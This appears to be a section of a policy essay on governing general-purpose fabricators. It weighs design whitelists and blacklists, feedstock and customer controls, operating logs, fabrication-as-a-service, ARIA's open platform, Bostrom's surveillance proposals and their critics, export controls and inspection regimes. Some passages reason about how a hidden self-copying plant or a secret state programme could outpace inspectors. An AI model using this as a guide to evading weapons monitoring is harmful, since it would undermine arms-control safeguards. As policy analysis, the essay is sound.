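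The maker of a restricted machine also has to choose between a list of forbidden designs and a list of permitted ones. A forbidden list lets a new weapon through until somebody notices it, while a permitted list makes a new medical device wait for approval. A forbidden list also has to contain or describe what it forbids, so it could be dangerous if stolen. New York's law lets the state build a library of gun files for software companies to use, with safeguards against theft. Many of those files are already online, so stealing them would do little harm compared with stealing a library of designs for weapons that aren't publicly known.

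A permitted list may be practical to run. If people submitted a million new designs a year and each took two hours to review, about 1,200 full-time reviewers could manage, which is a small staff for a technology that could replace much of modern industry. Delays and lost freedom would be a larger burden, and the reviewers would have a great deal of power over what everyone else could make.

Combinations of parts are harder to review than single parts. A user could choose about 166 million different sets of three from 1,000 approved parts. A reviewer who spent a minute on each set, working around the clock, would need more than 300 years. The list would therefore have to limit how parts fit together or include only finished products, and either rule would make the machine much less general.

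A forbidden list seems better for a 3D printer, whose worst products are guns. A permitted list looks safer for a nanofactory that could make weapons of mass destruction, at least until people understand what the machine can do. The owner could still make thousands of useful things, and reviewers could add more to the list every day.

Neither list is any use if a restricted machine can make an unrestricted one. Suppose a million restricted nanofactories are in use and one owner gets an unrestricted machine. It needs about 20 doublings to match their number. That takes two months at one doubling every three days, or less than two and a half days at Drexler's target speed, if power and feedstock allow. So the list has to exclude any parts that would let someone build an unrestricted fabricator, even though each might have innocent uses.

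A restriction on what a nanofactory can make can't exclude every tool that could help a team develop its own. People have used simple machine tools to make better ones for centuries, so a nanofactory that made good lathes and microscopes would give a skilled team slightly better equipment, but the team would still have to solve most of the problems the original developers solved. The restriction fails when the nanofactory supplies the difficult parts, such as working nanoscale tools.

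Somebody would also have to keep unrestricted machines, or designs for them, to develop new products and build the first restricted nanofactories. These unrestricted machines and designs would be very valuable to thieves. Drexler's sealed laboratories are meant to make theft harder, but information can leave them, including a complete design for an unrestricted nanofactory.

### Controlling the feedstock

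Controlling feedstock has a great advantage over checking design files because nobody has to work out what a design is for. If a machine needs special feedstock cartridges and each owner may buy only ten kilograms a month, that limits output whatever the owner makes, including copies of the machine.

Benchtop DNA machines could already be controlled through their supplies, since they need purified chemicals from specialist suppliers. These suppliers could sell only to registered owners and ask questions about unusually large orders. Legitimate laboratories would probably pay more as a result, and a supplier with a monopoly could raise prices steeply.

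Controls on a machine's supplies fail if users can use other materials instead. ARIA hopes to use proteins to make materials from "abundant, locally available molecules". This would help remote towns but leave regulators with no supplier to monitor. A designer could make a machine depend on one rare ingredient, but users would have a strong reason to find a substitute.

Every machine needs electricity, so monitoring power use could help reveal a state that was building an arsenal, but it would do almost nothing against one person making one dangerous thing. At 20 megajoules per kilogram, making a tonne of products takes about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, roughly half of what an average American home uses in a year. An electricity company wouldn't notice that. A million tonnes would take about 5.6 billion kilowatt-hours, which is hard to hide.

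### Customers and records

A seller can check who is buying a machine as well as who is ordering a product. New York's exemption for gunsmiths is strict: a buyer must have a state and a federal licence, and the attorney general must verify them before approving the sale. A similar rule for powerful fabricators would keep out most people who act on impulse, but also students, inventors and small companies in countries without a licensing office.

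Customer checks are weakest against insiders, such as a licensed biologist who wants to make a virus. They also don't cover anyone who steals the machine or buys it second-hand. A manufacturer could require each new owner to register before the machine will run, but this again depends on software that owners can't remove.

An operating log records what a machine has made. It doesn't stop anything directly, but it lets police trace a weapon, can deter people who fear being caught, and may help investigators connect jobs that looked harmless separately. If a common design turned out to be dangerous, the logs would show who had used it. The machine should send copies of its log elsewhere, because an intruder who controls the machine might alter the records stored on it.

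Companies would worry about trade secrets, since a full log would amount to a copy of their product plans. The machine could keep a digital fingerprint of each file instead. Investigators could then check the fingerprints for known dangerous files without seeing the companies' other files, but the fingerprints wouldn't help them recognise a new dangerous file.

Logs work best against crimes that people hope to get away with, such as selling guns. The few people who would accept their own death to cause a catastrophe aren't likely to care about arrest. A log can help stop them only if somebody reads it before the attack, which makes it a slow form of screening.

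### Own the machine or order from a service?

DNA screening works as well as it does because most people order synthetic DNA from a company, which sees the whole request, can ask a specialist to review it and can add a new threat to its database the same day. A benchtop synthesiser lets its owner make DNA without going through such a company, so any check has to happen inside the machine or through a connection to its manufacturer.

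An offline machine may run its check against an old database, and its owner has plenty of time to tamper with the machine. A connected machine can keep its check up to date and send difficult cases to a person, but it may expose confidential research and give hackers a way in. Washington's printer bill raised the same problem. Fabbaloo points out that some manufacturers must by law keep their machines offline because their designs are so sensitive.

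Today's benchtop machines make only short strands, but the 2024 framework covered them, and Joshua and colleagues include them in their 80 per cent target. Setting the rules before the machines improve makes sense, because a manufacturer can add a check to the next model much more easily than to thousands of machines already in customers' laboratories.

Selling fabrication as a service, instead of selling the machines, could allow tighter control. The strictest version is Bostrom's plan for a few closely monitored companies to make all DNA to order. Inspectors would have only a handful of sites to visit. With 3 million privately owned fabricators, if just one owner in 10,000 removed the controls, there would be 300 uncontrolled machines. A service also makes it easier to restrict what is made, since nobody outside the company can open the machine.

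Having to order from a service would slow honest users down and make them less independent. A hospital that is missing a valve couldn't get one that afternoon if the nearest site were two days away. Services would also let a few companies, or the government that controls them, decide what everyone else may have. Someone who hacked a large service would gain access to far more machines than someone who broke into one laboratory.

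A mixed system could avoid some of these problems. People could own limited machines for ordinary goods and send unusual orders to a service with a more capable machine. A hospital could have masks and valves approved in advance so it could make them immediately in an emergency. For machines that could help cause a catastrophe, ordering from a service seems clearly safer than private ownership, as long as independent inspectors watch the service too.

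### ARIA's open platform

Decisions that developers make years before the machines are powerful may determine whether any of these controls is possible. The 2025 draft thesis for ARIA's Universal Fabricators programme proposed sharing most of what the early stages produced. Teams would have to make their discovery platform, including its software, hardware and related intellectual property, freely available within five years of receiving funding. At the end of the programme, they would also share their data on processes and materials in a standard, open form, and show that outside laboratories could reproduce their methods of analysis.

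Companies could still patent particular materials and the recipes for making them. Jayapurna reasons that a patent on the platform would slow discovery for everyone, while a patent on one material gives a company a reason to mass-produce it. He asks readers to challenge this plan and wonders whether sharing such valuable data would discourage teams. The draft discusses the commercial risks of openness but not the risk of misuse.

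In late 2026 ARIA's page for the programme didn't mention open data or misuse. The omission isn't evidence of carelessness, because the programme's optical fibres, magnets and membranes aren't weapons, and a funder can deal with security in its contracts without publicising it.

At this stage the case for openness is strong. Other scientists can check the results, small companies can use them, and people who worry about misuse can see what the platform does. But if someone later turned the platform into a much more general machine, open designs would make several controls harder to apply. Anyone with enough skill could build a copy without the file check or the log, and there would be no single manufacturer to screen customers. Patents wouldn't help much, because a patent publishes the design and relies on courts to stop people from using it.

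ARIA could keep most of the benefits by reviewing each release separately. It could publish data on a magnet's strength immediately, while a general method for assembling proteins might need a closer look. Under the draft, ARIA would already decide at the end of each phase which teams to give more money. At the same meetings, reviewers could ask what a hostile user might do with the results, while ARIA could still withhold them.

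## What would governments have to do that controls on machines cannot?

A manufacturer can build a file check and a log into every machine it sells, but it has no control over machines that a state builds for itself. It also can't do much about a stolen machine, or a copy made from published designs, once somebody has removed the checks. Some harms don't require a forbidden product. A navy could track a rival's submarines with a million cheap sensors, each as harmless on its own as a fish finder. A state that doubled its factories fast enough could outgrow its neighbours even if it made only household goods such as kettles.

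### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four ways to keep a dangerous technology from devastating civilization. Governments could restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals far more effectively, or create much stronger global governance. He thinks only policing and global governance, used together, would protect against most kinds of vulnerability.

Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere, which Nick Bostrom thinks would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up some narrow lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might need less energy or a smaller plant. Slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't make up for making bombs easier to build. General-purpose fabrication would offer much more than cheaper electricity, so governments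 would find it harder to give up. A ban would be more realistic for something specific that few people want, such as machines that copy themselves outdoors.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković replies that restriction looks hopeless only because nobody has mapped which technologies lead to which others, just as a broken-down car may look beyond repair to a driver who knows nothing about engines. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies and mark the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. This seems worth trying, but an accurate map would also show attackers which technologies to pursue, and early maps can be wrong. *Engines of Creation* was an early map, and Drexler, its author, later dismissed grey goo, the danger it made famous, as a distraction.

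Changing motives would do little to stop lone attackers, because one person anywhere may be enough to cause a catastrophe. It is more promising for states, because there are few of them. Bostrom points out that a weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

His example of very effective policing is a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings for suspicious activity, and officials review anything it flags. They can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He estimates that at $140 a year per person, this would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

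Ordinary policing would not be reliable enough against a weapon that could end civilization in one use. Suppose 1,000 people a year tried to use one. For a 90 per cent chance that none succeeded in ten years, police could miss no more than about one attempt in 95,000. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's people refused to take part in the policing, about ten attempts a year would go unpoliced. Bostrom therefore thinks policing would need global governance behind it. He compares a state that refused to take part, even out of respect for its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

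Global governance would also have to restrain states, which domestic surveillance can't do. Such surveillance might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

### Surveillance, tyranny and false alarms

Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and does not say whether the world should adopt these measures, all things considered. His critics have focused on what a government might do with so much power.

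In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a state able to prevent a catastrophe might not do so. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, but almost every country has them because they benefit a small, politically active group. He also thinks good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an engineered disease without surveillance. One reader replied that Bostrom was discussing a technology that devastates civilization by default, so those defences must already have failed. The reply is correct, but it limits the case for surveillance to threats that other defences can't stop, and we may not know in advance which threats those are.

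Existing surveillance partly supports the critics. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has greatly reduced the cost and labour of watching a population, and predictive policing lets governments act against opponents in advance. American police departments have used it too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who found that even democracies with robust oversight frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

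A bad world government might also be very hard to remove. On Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He feared that people who turned to world government to prevent catastrophes might help create one. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats such a regime as a possible existential catastrophe even if humanity survived, because people might never escape it.

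Most totalitarian regimes have lasted only a few decades, as *Stable totalitarianism* points out. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan attributes this to their trouble finding loyal successors. A totalitarian state with freer rivals has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas or fall dangerously far behind. World government would remove that pressure by removing the rivals. General-purpose fabrication could weaken it even without world government, because a state that could make everything at home would lose less by closing its borders.

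Ćirković adds that surveillance might create more of the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, though real people have become violent after persecution. The effect would also have to be large to matter much, because if Bostrom is right that halving the number of such people would barely reduce the risk, doubling it should barely increase it. Surveillance that stopped most of these people could still be worthwhile.

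False alarms may be a bigger problem. Suppose a system found all 8,000 people worldwide who might want to destroy a city, but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other people. It would accuse eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for each person it correctly flagged. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter. Meeting that ratio would still require a false-alarm rate of no more than one in 10,000.

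Governments could also do all this for a threat that never appears, since nanofactories may turn out to be impossible. Monitoring everyone for 30 years, at $140 a person a year, would cost more than $30 trillion. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against existential risk do more harm than good, and cites many historical precedents.

Waiting for proof is also risky, because a surveillance system would take years to build, while Bostrom thinks an attack might come with only hours or days of warning. He suggests building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. He accepts that this could amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and would reduce the danger by requiring several independent bodies to approve any use and by showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent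 a worse one built in a panic. That holds only if the safeguards survive a later panic, when a frightened government might remove them and keep the surveillance.

### Licences and second keys

Governments could start with measures that cover far fewer people. Bostrom suggests tracking important biological materials and equipment, making suppliers check their customers, expanding background checks in certain laboratories and improving systems for whistleblowers. He warns that these would address only some threats and might work only temporarily.

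A background check can reveal a criminal record or a false identity, but it can't reliably reveal an intention the person hasn't acted on. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had worked with the bacterium for years. Renewing licences regularly would help a little, since people change.

A rule that two licensed people must approve every job on an unrestricted machine might help more. It would restore the need for an accomplice, which a fabricator might otherwise remove. Armed forces use a similar rule for nuclear weapons. If one licence holder in 10,000 were willing to cause a catastrophe, the chance that two chosen at random were both willing would be one in 100 million. An attacker could try to recruit a colleague, but with each attempt would risk being reported to the police.

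Licences don't restrain a government that wants to misuse its own machines. Other governments have to restrain it by withholding the equipment or inspecting its use.

### Export controls on machines

Many governments already restrict exports of manufacturing equipment with military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, lists precision machine tools that could make centrifuge parts. The United States controls exports of automated machines that make DNA strands longer than 1,500 letters, and in 2021 it extended the controls to the software that runs them. In September 2024 it added some metal 3D printers that monitor a part and correct the process while building it. These rules don't cover ordinary desktop printers, and governments didn't design them for a machine that can make nearly anything.

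Chip-making shows where export controls can work. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and from 2019 the Dutch government kept it from selling them to China. One government could cut off the commercial supply because the machines are so hard to make. China responded by working hard to develop its own, so the controls gained time but didn't remove the threat of a rival supply.

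The first nanofactories or fully automated robot factories might be hard to make, and controls on them could give other countries time to prepare. But if the machines can copy themselves, one leak may be enough, because a single smuggled fabricator, unlike a smuggled machine tool, could soon become thousands. A smuggled design file might do the same for a state that could already build the first machine. If officials had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 200 independent smuggling attempts, the chance that they would stop all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent.

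Strict controls also give excluded states a reason to build their own fabricators without built-in limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, dealt with a similar problem by promising states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted inspections. Governments could offer restricted fabricators on similar terms. Recipients could still use this help to make weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

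### Why counting weapons would fail

Arms-control inspectors have mostly counted large objects that take a long time to make. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year until it expired in February 2026. Under an earlier treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock.

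Counting weapons reassures a rival only if nobody can add many more before the next count. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, applies the same idea to materials. It aims to detect the diversion of eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within about a month, because a state could quickly turn the plutonium into a weapon. It allows more time for materials that need more processing.

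Fast fabricators would make the time between inspections much harder to set. Suppose a state hides a plant of mass m and wants weapons of total mass M. The plant makes its own mass in products every T days. If it first copies itself until the machinery weighs M, then switches to weapons, the time needed is

t = T × (1 + log₂(M/m)).

If it can't copy itself, the time is T × M/m. The table assumes 1,000 tonnes of weapons and enough power, feedstock and finished designs.

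| Hidden plant | Copies itself, T = 3 days | Cannot copy itself, T = 3 days | Copies itself, T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | 33 days | 8 years | 11 years |
| 1 kilogram | 63 days | 8,200 years | 21 years |

Inspectors who make sure that any hidden plant is 1,000 times smaller gain 1,000 times as much warning if it is an ordinary factory, but only 30 more days if it copies itself every three days. Counting plants wouldn't solve the problem either, because no search could find every kilogram of machinery in a large country.

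Power use would give inspectors only an ambiguous clue. At 20 megajoules per kilogram, making the 1,000 tonnes of weapons in three days would take about 77 megawatts, roughly as much as a large data centre uses. A satellite might detect the heat without showing what was inside the building. Inspectors would need the right to enter at short notice, and probably permanent cameras or staff on site.

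Watching the gate, as inspectors did at the Votkinsk missile plant, wouldn't be enough for a general-purpose factory, because parts for a small drone are easier than a missile to hide among ordinary goods. Inspectors would do better to check whether the machines still had their built-in limits, especially on making more machines. An agreement could also require every fabricator to use one essential part that only a few closely watched plants may produce. Inspectors would then count those parts instead of everything the machines made, which would work until somebody found another way to make the part.

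Governments would still have other things worth inspecting even if production became very fast. A state would still need a source of uranium. New missiles would need test flights, and many weapons would need trained crews or tested software. None of these would reveal every arsenal, but hiding all of them would be harder than hiding only a factory.

States may refuse to let inspectors see so much. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and talks to create one collapsed in 2001 after the United States objected, partly because inspections might expose commercial and defence secrets. Inspecting a general-purpose factory would expose more secrets than inspecting a vaccine plant, because the factory would make many more kinds of product.

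Governments would also have to respond in time. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the UN Security Council didn't impose its first sanctions until December 2006. In the three-day example, a state could finish its arsenal within 33 days. Bostrom suggests that a world body could keep some nuclear weapons in case a state broke a disarmament agreement. A body that policed fabricators might similarly need to have its own factories and defences ready. Anyone who captured that body would then control them.

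### Which warning signs could governments watch for?

Inspection agreements take a long time to negotiate, so governments would need to begin well before dangerous machines existed. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before states began signing it in 1993, and it took effect four years later. Several experts interviewed for Open Philanthropy's 2015 review expected clear signs before atomically precise manufacturing became dangerous, unless a government developed it in secret, but the review listed the length of that warning as an open question.

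The first four rows below are based on milestones Phoenix described to GiveWell, and the last applies the same idea to robot factories.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Motors that move nanoscale tools | Researchers can build objects about a thousandth of a millimetre across | Still far too slow to make anything large |
| A "proto-nanofactory" with no onboard computer | The basic method works | It might never become fast or cheap |
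| Nanoscale computers and assembly lines | Rapid copying may be close | Other industries may want them too |
| Materials strong and conductive enough for the machinery | A likely cause of delay has gone | Better materials have many ordinary uses |
| Robots that make their own motors and chips | Factories could soon multiply with few workers | A company may exaggerate or hide how much people still do |

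Phoenix thought the stage with nanoscale motors might last five to ten years, with machines placing billions of molecules a second. Even at ten billion atoms a second, assembling a kilogram of carbon would take about 160 million years. This stage would therefore give governments a visible warning while the machines were still nearly harmless. Moving beyond this stage would require machines that make more machines, so governments should pay most attention to any system that produces working parts for itself.

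A secret programme might show outsiders none of this. Phoenix thought one could succeed in as little as ten years. He pointed out that a government could hire competent scientists who weren't famous, so people watching for leading physicists and chemists to stop publishing might miss the programme. The government could also prepare designs in advance and use them as soon as the tools existed.

A government's secret effort to build a nanofactory might not show up in its budget at first. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, according to Open Philanthropy. That is $15 million a year, about 1 per cent of what the United States budgeted for nanotechnology in 2015. Building a nanofactory would presumably cost far more, but a government could hide the early work inside an ordinary research programme.

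AI makes the experts' expectation less reliable. If research that would have taken ten years took three, the warning period would be shorter than the time between the Chemical Weapons Convention's first signatures and its entry into force. AI could also replace many of the scientists whose hiring, silence or leaks might have exposed a secret project, and it could prepare far more designs in advance. Experiments would still need laboratories, instruments and supplies, so monitors should rely less on published papers and more on what automated laboratories buy and build.

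Marblestone suggested periodic reviews of the science and its risks. With AI doing much of the research, a review every few years could miss most of the warning period. Governments could instead fund a small permanent team with access to unpublished results and the right to question companies and laboratories. Governments could also agree in advance how to respond to each warning sign. The sales ban in California's printer law similarly depends on a technical standard that doesn't exist yet. A law on fabricators could require licences and inspections as soon as independent experts confirmed that a machine had made most of its own working parts.
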